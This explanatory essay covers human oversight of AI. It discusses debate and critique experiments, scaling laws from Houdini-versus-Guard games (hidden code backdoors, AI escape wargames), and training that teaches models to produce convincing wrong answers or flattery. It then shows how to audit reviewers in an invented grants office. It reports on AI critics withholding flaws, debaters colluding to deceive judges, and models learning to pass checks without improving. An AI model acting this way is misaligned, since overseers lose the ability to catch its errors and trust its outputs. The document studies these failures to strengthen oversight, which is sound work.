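When an AI recommends ending a farm subsidy, a reviewer can check that it read the data and calculated the gain correctly. The reviewer can also repeat the calculation with the harvest measured per hectare and per dollar spent. The choice of measure didn't matter if both lead to the same recommendation. If they lead to different ones, no further calculation can show which measure is right, because that depends on what the subsidy is for.

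The reviewer has to decide what the subsidy is for, and the revised standard doesn't help with that. The analysts whose choices mostly followed a coin flip show how easily an AI can settle such a question without anyone noticing. A reviewer can still reduce the work by separating the parts of a conclusion they can check from the parts they can't, and spending most of their time on the latter.

### Letting AIs argue in front of a judge

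Much work, such as a long legal argument or a big computer program, falls between a formula that anyone can test and a choice with no right answer. People could check it in principle, but not in the time they have. Researchers have proposed using AI to help them. The problem of how people or weaker AIs can supervise stronger AIs is known as scalable oversight.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. The idea is that a dishonest debater has to defend its lie wherever the opponent attacks it, and the judge only has to settle the narrow point on which the two finally disagree. In a small demonstration, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels,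 and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models and people. The judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, while the debaters could read and quote it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong. But it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see. Much of the benefit in the early experiments may therefore have come from the debaters quoting the text.

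More recent studies have given judges questions on which they already hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. AI judges given human profiles were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the people.

An AI judge may have known the answer before the debate began. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) deals with this by recording what each judge believed beforehand, just as an auditor needs a reviewer's unaided judgement to measure the effect of advice. Debate raised the accuracy of the human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). According to its title, weaker AI models did not correct their judgements in the same way, so experiments with AI judges may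 be a poor guide to what people would do. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, has a p-value of 1.0 and so is not evidence of a real effect.

Critique is a simpler arrangement in which one model points out flaws in another's work and a person decides whether they are real. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to meaningfully help human judges once they have seen the output of an AI they know is usually right. Critique usually puts judges in this position.

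### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the AI being overseen. They had language models play four games in which a "Houdini" tries to evade oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

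Each model also had separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game, because general ability may help one side more than the other. In debate, more capable models were better judges but no better at persuading a judge. In the game about hidden flaws in code, general ability helped the Houdinis more because stronger models more often produced a working flaw, not because they disguised it better.

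Engels and colleagues then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each work 90 per cent of the time would both succeed only 81 per cent of the time. Even so, several small steps can be safer than one large one. The table gives the estimated success rates with the best number of steps when the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer.

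| Game | The overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The 51.7 per cent success rate in Debate is close to no oversight at all, because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. The rates in the other games are much lower, but random play almost never wins those games. The rates generally fall further as the gap widens.

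These estimates come from simple games between models available in early 2025, with no human overseers, and the researchers had to instruct the models to misbehave. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to a ministry or a hospital, but the general pattern is more credible. It means that an organisation can't assume an oversight method that works today will still work after the next upgrade.

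### Whether a judge who needs AI critics is independent

Suppose Greta, a programmer, is reviewing code written by an AI, and a second AI, acting as critic, warns that a function will crash if a customer's order list is empty. Greta would never have thought of this, but she runs the function with an empty list and it crashes. Her judgement on that point meets the revised standard because, although she needed the critic to find the flaw, she confirmed it herself.

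If the critic reports no flaws, Greta has nothing to run. She can read the whole program or take the critic's silence as reassurance, as the mammogram readers may have done when the software left a cancer unmarked. Her independence therefore covers only the flaws the critic reports. A dishonest critic could exploit this by withholding flaws it finds. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to point them out, but Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

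Adding a different model as a second critic helps if it misses different flaws from the first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programs contain a serious flaw and that the first critic finds 80 of them without raising false alarms. It passes 920 programs, of which 20, or 2.2 per cent, are flawed. A second critic that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would find 16 of those 20, leaving 0.4 per cent of the programs that pass both critics flawed. If it shared most of the first critic's weaknesses and found only five, the figure would be 1.6 per cent. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so 1.6 per cent may be more realistic.

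Known-answer tests help show how far to trust a critic when it reports no flaws. Greta's employer can give the critic programs with flaws that people have already found, mixed with programs known to be sound. As a rule of thumb, if the critic misses none of n flaws, its true miss rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. A critic that finds all 60 flaws in a test could therefore still have a miss rate of up to about 5 per cent. The result applies only to flaws like those in the test, and a flaw that an AI had deliberately hidden might be much harder to find.

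Human spot checks can reveal problems that all the AIs miss. Someone picks approved programs at random and examines them completely, without any AI. If 2 per cent of approved programs are flawed and the examiner recognises every flaw, checking 150 programs gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one flawed program. If one in 1,000 is flawed, the chance falls to 14 per cent. Spot checks can show that an AI critic has become unreliable, but they can't rule out a rare disaster. They also require the organisation to keep at least a few people who can do the whole job unaided, a skill the revised standard no longer requires of everyone else.

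### Training that makes errors more convincing

Reviewers' approval can also change the AI, because companies often train models to earn high ratings from people. If the raters can't fully check an answer, this training rewards answers that merely look correct as well as those that are correct.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied raters who had only a few minutes per answer. They trained language models on human approval, or on a model of it, and asked people to judge answers produced before and after training. Approval rose, but the answers were not correct more often. People's rate of accepting wrong answers increased by 24.1 per cent on questions about a long text and by 18.3 per cent on programming tasks. Although nobody had asked them to deceive, the trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the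 simple tests people tried.

Such training makes later approvals less informative. Suppose reviewers approve 80 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. An approval then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If training raises the approval rate for wrong answers to 60 per cent, an approval multiplies those odds by only 1.33, even though the reviewers are as skilled and careful as before.

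The effect has also appeared in a widely used product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company later said that an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery differs from a convincing error, but both can earn approval from people who don't or can't check.

One possible remedy is to give the raters better help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a judge decides whether to reward a model's answer after seeing a critic's argument about it. This could mean the model is rewarded less often for persuasive errors, but the training would depend on the critic, whose omissions the judge can't see.

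Checks that leave no room for persuasion are safer. An AI's presentation can't change whether a mathematical map sends two inputs to the same output. But training can also teach a model to exploit a mechanical check, such as a set of software tests that covers only the common cases. A company that trains a model against one check should keep another out of training, such as full human inspection of a random sample. If the model's ratings on the first check rise while its accuracy in the sample stays flat or falls, the model is probably learning to pass the check without getting better at the task.

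## Choosing a standard and auditing against it

An organisation has to choose between counterfactual independence and several rival standards before it can audit anyone. The same person can meet one standard and fail another. An example is Hana, an invented reviewer in a council office that decides 10,000 home-insulation grant applications a year.

An AI reads each application and recommends paying or refusing. Hana sees the recommendation, spends about ten minutes on the file and signs. The AI gets 94 per cent of applications right. Hana and her four colleagues would get 90 per cent right if they spent 40 minutes on each file without it, and they get 95 per cent right with it. When the AI is wrong, they overrule it only 27 per cent of the time, although they would get 60 per cent of those applications right alone.

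Hana may overrule the AI whenever she likes, but she has to send her manager a written justification each time. The AI refuses every late application, although the rules make an exception for people who were ill. Reviewers usually let these mistaken refusals stand. The council bought the system without testing whether reviewers would catch its mistakes.

### One reviewer, six standards

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an effective human overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

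Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the human reasons that matter to the decision. They also require at least one person who designs or runs the arrangement to understand what it can do and accept responsibility for the results.

Joint accuracy is a simpler standard. It requires the reviewer and the AI to be more accurate together than the AI would be alone, which Schoeffer and colleagues call complementarity.

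In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) proposes that the main test come before a public agency buys an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic review and approval.

The management scholar Nicolai Foss proposed three conditions for human review of AI recommendations in a November 2026 essay, according to Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*. Reviewers need the expertise to know what would make a recommendation questionable. They need independence, which means considering alternatives instead of accepting the AI's framing. They also need effective authority, including time, information and freedom from pressures that make approval automatic.

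| Standard | Hana's result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual independence | Passes ability, fails influence and procedure | She could do the work alone, but she sees the advice first and often follows it when it is wrong |
| Sterz's conditions | Mostly passes | Her overrides take effect and she wants the right result, but nobody told her how the AI treats late applications |
| Responsiveness to reasons | Fails | Illness should affect the decision and usually doesn't |
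| Joint accuracy | Passes | 95 per cent, compared with 94 for the AI alone |
| Justification before deployment | Fails | The council had no evidence that the review would work |
| Foss's conditions | Passes expertise, fails independence, authority doubtful | She starts from the AI's answer, and overruling it costs her a memo |

Joint accuracy is closest to what applicants need, but it measures only how reviewers perform with the AI the office has today. Suppose an update cut the AI's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent. If the reviewers still overruled 27 per cent of its mistakes, 1,460 of its 2,000 wrong recommendations a year would go through. If they decided those files as well as they would alone, and their accuracy alone on such files stayed at 60 per cent, 800 would go through. Testing for independence shows how much of this protection the office has, so it is the better standard if the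 review is meant to guard against the AI going wrong.

Sterz and Foss's conditions are more useful for finding out why a review failed than for proving that one works. An auditor can check most of them by reading job descriptions and watching people work, but a reviewer could meet nearly all of them and still follow bad advice. Responsiveness to reasons exposes a fault in the system that Hana could not remove, however skilled she was. The office could fix it by having programmers teach the AI to look for medical evidence.

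Green's standard has to be applied first, and it puts the burden on the council rather than on Hana. The EDPS similarly warns against adding a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

Independence has some official support. *Human rights in the loop* (2026), a Digital Society & Policy blog post, reports that in September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output hasn't simply shaped. The post adds that reviewers need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

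Such requirements are hard to enforce from outside. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify that an office can override an AI. That is true if both only read the office's paperwork, but either could learn much more from test results.

### Four questions that point to a test

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer do the task alone? | Plant errors to see whether the ability survives the advice | Find out whether the reviewer can check the result |
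| Can the reviewer check the result? | Supply wrong results and see whether the check exposes them | Stop counting the approval as a safeguard and test the AI directly |
| Does a right answer exist, soon enough to use? | Score the reviewer, the AI and the two together | Randomise the advice and measure the flip rate |
| Would an error be very costly or irreversible? | Get a separate judgement in every case before acting | Judge a random sample without the AI |

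Answering the first two questions requires a test, because experts tend to overrate what they could do alone. The answers may also differ between tasks within one job. An inspector can find out whether a house has uninsulated walls, but there may be no right answer to whether a rented-out annexe counts as part of the home. The grants office therefore needs both planted errors and randomised advice.

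Some reviewers can neither do the task nor check the result. A claims handler might receive a fraud score that an AI calculated from thousands of accounts the handler can't see. Having the handler approve each score adds nothing. The insurer would learn more by comparing past scores with the results of full investigations, including investigations of some claims the AI rated as honest.

### A year's audit of the grants office

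Reviewing 10,000 files with AI advice, at ten minutes each, takes 1,667 hours, about one full-time job shared between five people. Reviewing every file independently, at 40 minutes each, would take 6,667 hours, or four full-time jobs. The office can instead have its reviewers judge a random 5 per cent of files without seeing the AI's output or their colleague's decision. This adds about 333 hours, or 20 per cent, to the time spent on review.

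Council inspectors already visit 500 randomly chosen homes a year, whatever the office decided, so the audit uses those 500 files and gets the right answers at no extra cost. An office without inspectors could save money by investigating only the files on which the blind and original decisions differ because, as with the bail decisions in Dane County, files on which they agree can't show which set is more accurate. If the decisions differ on 55 of the 500 files, and the original is right on 40 and the blind one on 15, the advised reviewers were right on 25 more files, which makes their accuracy five percentage points higher.

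To plant errors, the auditor adds 200 closed files to the ordinary queue, 100 with wrong advice and 100 with correct advice. The files come from homes that inspectors visited in earlier years. If the developer didn't train the AI on these files, running it on four years of them produces about 120 real mistakes, so the auditor doesn't have to invent any. The share of wrong recommendations in the queue rises only from 6.0 to 6.9 per cent, which gives reviewers little reason to become more suspicious. For comparison, other reviewers judge the 100 files with wrong advice without seeing the advice.

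Reviewers also have to be able to detect the planted error from what they are shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in its details. The file on Hana's screen therefore has to include something that contradicts the wrong advice.

Finally, the reviewers decide 200 closed files that require a judgement call, with a coin flip determining the AI's advice. The coin flip doesn't affect any applicant's grant, because the office settled these cases long ago.

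| Part of the audit | Files | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sample | 500 | 40 | 333 |
| Files with correct or wrong advice | 200 | 10 | 33 |
| Unaided judgements of the files with wrong advice | 100 | 40 | 67 |
| Judgement calls with randomised advice | 200 | 10 | 33 |
| Total | | | 467 |

The audit adds 28 per cent to the 1,667 hours of ordinary review, not counting preparation time. Review and audit together take about a third as long as independent review of every file.

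Before anyone opens a file, the office writes down the pass marks and how it will calculate each score. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have no agreed measure of appropriate reliance, so two auditors could otherwise reach different verdicts from the same answers. The invented results are:

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy, blind sample | At least 85% | 90% | Pass |
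| Wrong advice rejected | At most 15 points below unaided accuracy on the same files | 27%, compared with 60% | Fail |
| Correct advice accepted | At least 95% | 99% | Pass |
| Flip rate on judgement calls | At most 30 points | 36 points | Unclear |

The margin of error for unaided accuracy is about 2.6 points, so the reviewers clearly pass that test. They lose 33 points when they see wrong advice, with a margin of 13, so they clearly fail that one. The flip rate also has a margin of 13 points, so the true figure could be on either side of the limit.

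Time could explain part of the 33-point loss. Reviewers had 40 minutes for the unaided judgements but only ten when they saw the advice, so they might have missed some of the errors even without it. The auditor could separate the effect of time from the effect of the advice by limiting half of the unaided judgements to ten minutes. If reviewers did badly on those too, the office would need to give them more time, whatever it did about the AI's influence.

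### What follows a failure

If the reviewers had failed the blind test, the first remedy would be to retrain them, then have them practice regularly without the AI and take the test again. But in the example they know the grant rules well enough and stop applying them when the AI disagrees, so more lessons on the rules would probably achieve little.

Changing the workflow is a better response. The office could give reviewers more time, drop the memo to the manager, or have someone judge refusals without seeing the AI's answer. The office then has to repeat the planted-error test, because even a sensible change may not work. Doctors in the heart-sound trial, for example, did no better when they answered before seeing the AI's answer. Neely (2026) uses that trial in *A human in the loop is not a control* to argue that a person who can't see the error doesn't control it.

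Discussing difficult files with colleagues might also help. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that oversight depends on relationships between professionals, and that an AI's apparent certainty can discourage people from asking each other for advice. She doesn't test whether restoring those conversations improves decisions, but the office could, by comparing a team that discusses difficult files with one that doesn't.

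If the new workflow also fails, the office should rely less on the reviewers. It could spend the money on more inspections and a faster appeal process, and stop telling applicants that a person has checked the AI's recommendation. It would then have to treat the decisions as automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

Withdrawal makes sense when the AI's mistakes do too much harm and neither reviewers nor appeals correct enough of them. The office should decide in advance what would trigger withdrawal, such as an inspection finding that the AI refuses a fifth of eligible disabled applicants. The office also needs a way to continue without the AI. Unaided review would take 5,000 more hours a year, and a manager who can't find three more full-time reviewers will be tempted to excuse almost any result.

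### Where to set the pass mark

No calculation can settle how safe is safe enough because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no ground truth for it. But the harm that errors would cause can still rule out some pass marks.

The AI makes 600 wrong recommendations a year, and a catch rate of 27 per cent leaves 438 of them in place. The pass mark is a catch rate of 45 per cent, 15 points below the unaided rate of 60 per cent, and would leave 330. If a new workflow reached the pass mark by adding two minutes to every file, it would take 333 extra hours a year to prevent 108 errors, or about three hours each. That is probably worthwhile if an error means an appeal or a winter in a cold house. A hospital checking drug doses would accept far more staff time to prevent each error, and should set a stricter mark.

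Chance also affects the results, and a team whose true performance is exactly at the pass mark will fall below it in about half of all audits. The office therefore has to decide beforehand how to handle an unclear result, such as the one for the flip rate. Where errors do little harm and can be reversed, it can let the team continue and test more files. Where errors are dangerous, it should treat an unclear result as a failure until further tests show otherwise. Cutting the 13-point margin on the planted errors to five would take nearly seven times as many files.

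The people being audited shouldn't set the pass mark. The review that Green proposes would be a good time to publish it, before anyone knows what figure the office can reach.

### Figures that mislead on their own

Managers often judge reviewers by how often they overrule the AI, because software records overrides automatically. Schoeffer and colleagues show why this is a poor measure. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time and people accept 70 per cent of its recommendations, their final accuracy could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if all the recommendations they reject are correct, to 100 per cent, if all the ones they reject are wrong.

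In the grants office, reviewers overrule 2.2 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The AI is right 94 per cent of the time, so the final accuracy could be anywhere from 91.8 to 96.2 per cent, depending on how many of the overrides are correct. The override rate is conclusive only when it is very high. Reviewers who overrule an AI more than twice as often as it is wrong must end up less accurate than the AI, which in this office means any override rate above 12 per cent.

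People can also overrule an AI fairly often without being very good at telling when it is wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues re-examined a 2021 experiment in which an AI was right about 67 per cent of the time. Participants accepted between 86 and 88 per cent of its recommendations and were right about 61 per cent of the time, close to what they would have scored by rejecting recommendations at random.

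When reviewers can adjust a number, the size of their corrections matters as well as how often they make them. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people tended to make smaller adjustments to recommendations with larger errors, a pattern that a count of adjustments would not have shown.

Average review times can be just as misleading. The office's average would still be ten minutes if reviewers spent two minutes on each of 9,000 files and 82 minutes on each of the other 1,000. A short review may mean that an expert had an easy case, and a long one may mean that the reviewer took a break. But very short times can expose a failure, because nobody can read a 30-page application in 20 seconds.

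Written reasons can mislead too. Few of the analysts in Anthropic's trial mentioned the AI in theirs. Heil gives an example from a workshop, where users of Microsoft's Copilot checked that an answer had sources but not whether anyone had updated them that year. They could have truthfully written that they had checked the sources.

Hana's office makes the problem worse by asking for reasons only when someone overrules the AI. If the memo takes five minutes, disagreeing takes 50% longer than agreeing. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) summarises an essay by the law professor Thomas Smith about institutions that work this way. Smith argues that deferring to a better adviser can be rational every time and still, over a career, erode the capacities that human control depends on. The office could reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons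 in a random sample of approvals.

These records are still worth keeping. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining correction rates, review times and reasons together with detailed reviews of individual cases, since a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean oversight is good.

### How people could game the audit

People have a reason to manipulate any figure that affects their jobs. Suppose a manager requires reviewers to overrule 5 per cent of recommendations, and they meet the target by picking files at random. Of 500 overrides a year, about 30 would correct a mistake and 470 would create one. Accuracy would fall from the AI's 94 per cent to 89.6 per cent, while the office would report more active oversight. Reviewers could meet a minimum review time even more easily, by leaving the file open.

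Reviewers could try to spot the test files and check them more carefully. The auditor can detect this by comparing the catch rate on planted errors with that on the AI's real mistakes among the 500 inspected homes. With about 30 real mistakes a year, the comparison can reveal only a large difference, but a team that caught 80 per cent of the planted errors and 27 per cent of the real ones would need to explain the gap. In the blind sample, reviewers might secretly use another AI, as some programmers did in the pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin.

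Managers have more opportunities than reviewers to manipulate the test. They could choose easy files, announce the week of the test, or lower the pass mark after seeing the results. Baum and Laux suggest dividing oversight into layers, with different people watching individual decisions, reviewing overall patterns and checking legal compliance. Someone from outside Hana's team should therefore choose the files and keep them secret, while the pass marks stay public. The AI's developer shouldn't see the files either, since it could train the system to do well on them.

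### A thousand targets in a day

A review that works at ten minutes per file may fail when the same number of reviewers must handle more decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality if the reviewer lacks usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene or a way to change the outcome.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes a case of extreme volume and irreversible errors. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

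The AI's role in the school strike is disputed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

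A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself prove that the review was superficial. Seven people working around the clock could spend ten minutes on each target, and 28 could spend 40. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war began. To judge the review, an investigator would need to know how many people examined each target, for how long, and what they saw before seeing the AI's output.

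Independence from the AI would not have been enough if the intelligence was out of date, because a reviewer who studied the same records without the AI could have made the same mistake. The check would also have needed new evidence, such as a recent image of the building, just as Heil's Copilot users needed to find out how old their sources were.

The grants office can examine a sample of its decisions afterwards, because it can still pay an applicant it wrongly refused. A military audit of past strikes might improve later ones but can't reverse any, so each target needs an independent judgement before the strike. The form of approval also matters. Baum and Laux distinguish a system that waits for a person's approval from one that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. When reviewers fall behind, the first slows down, while the second keeps acting without review.

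If an independent judgement takes 40 minutes, seven reviewers on duty at all times can complete about 250 in a day. A commander who wants 1,000 strikes in a day has to find more reviewers, accept a weaker review or order fewer strikes.
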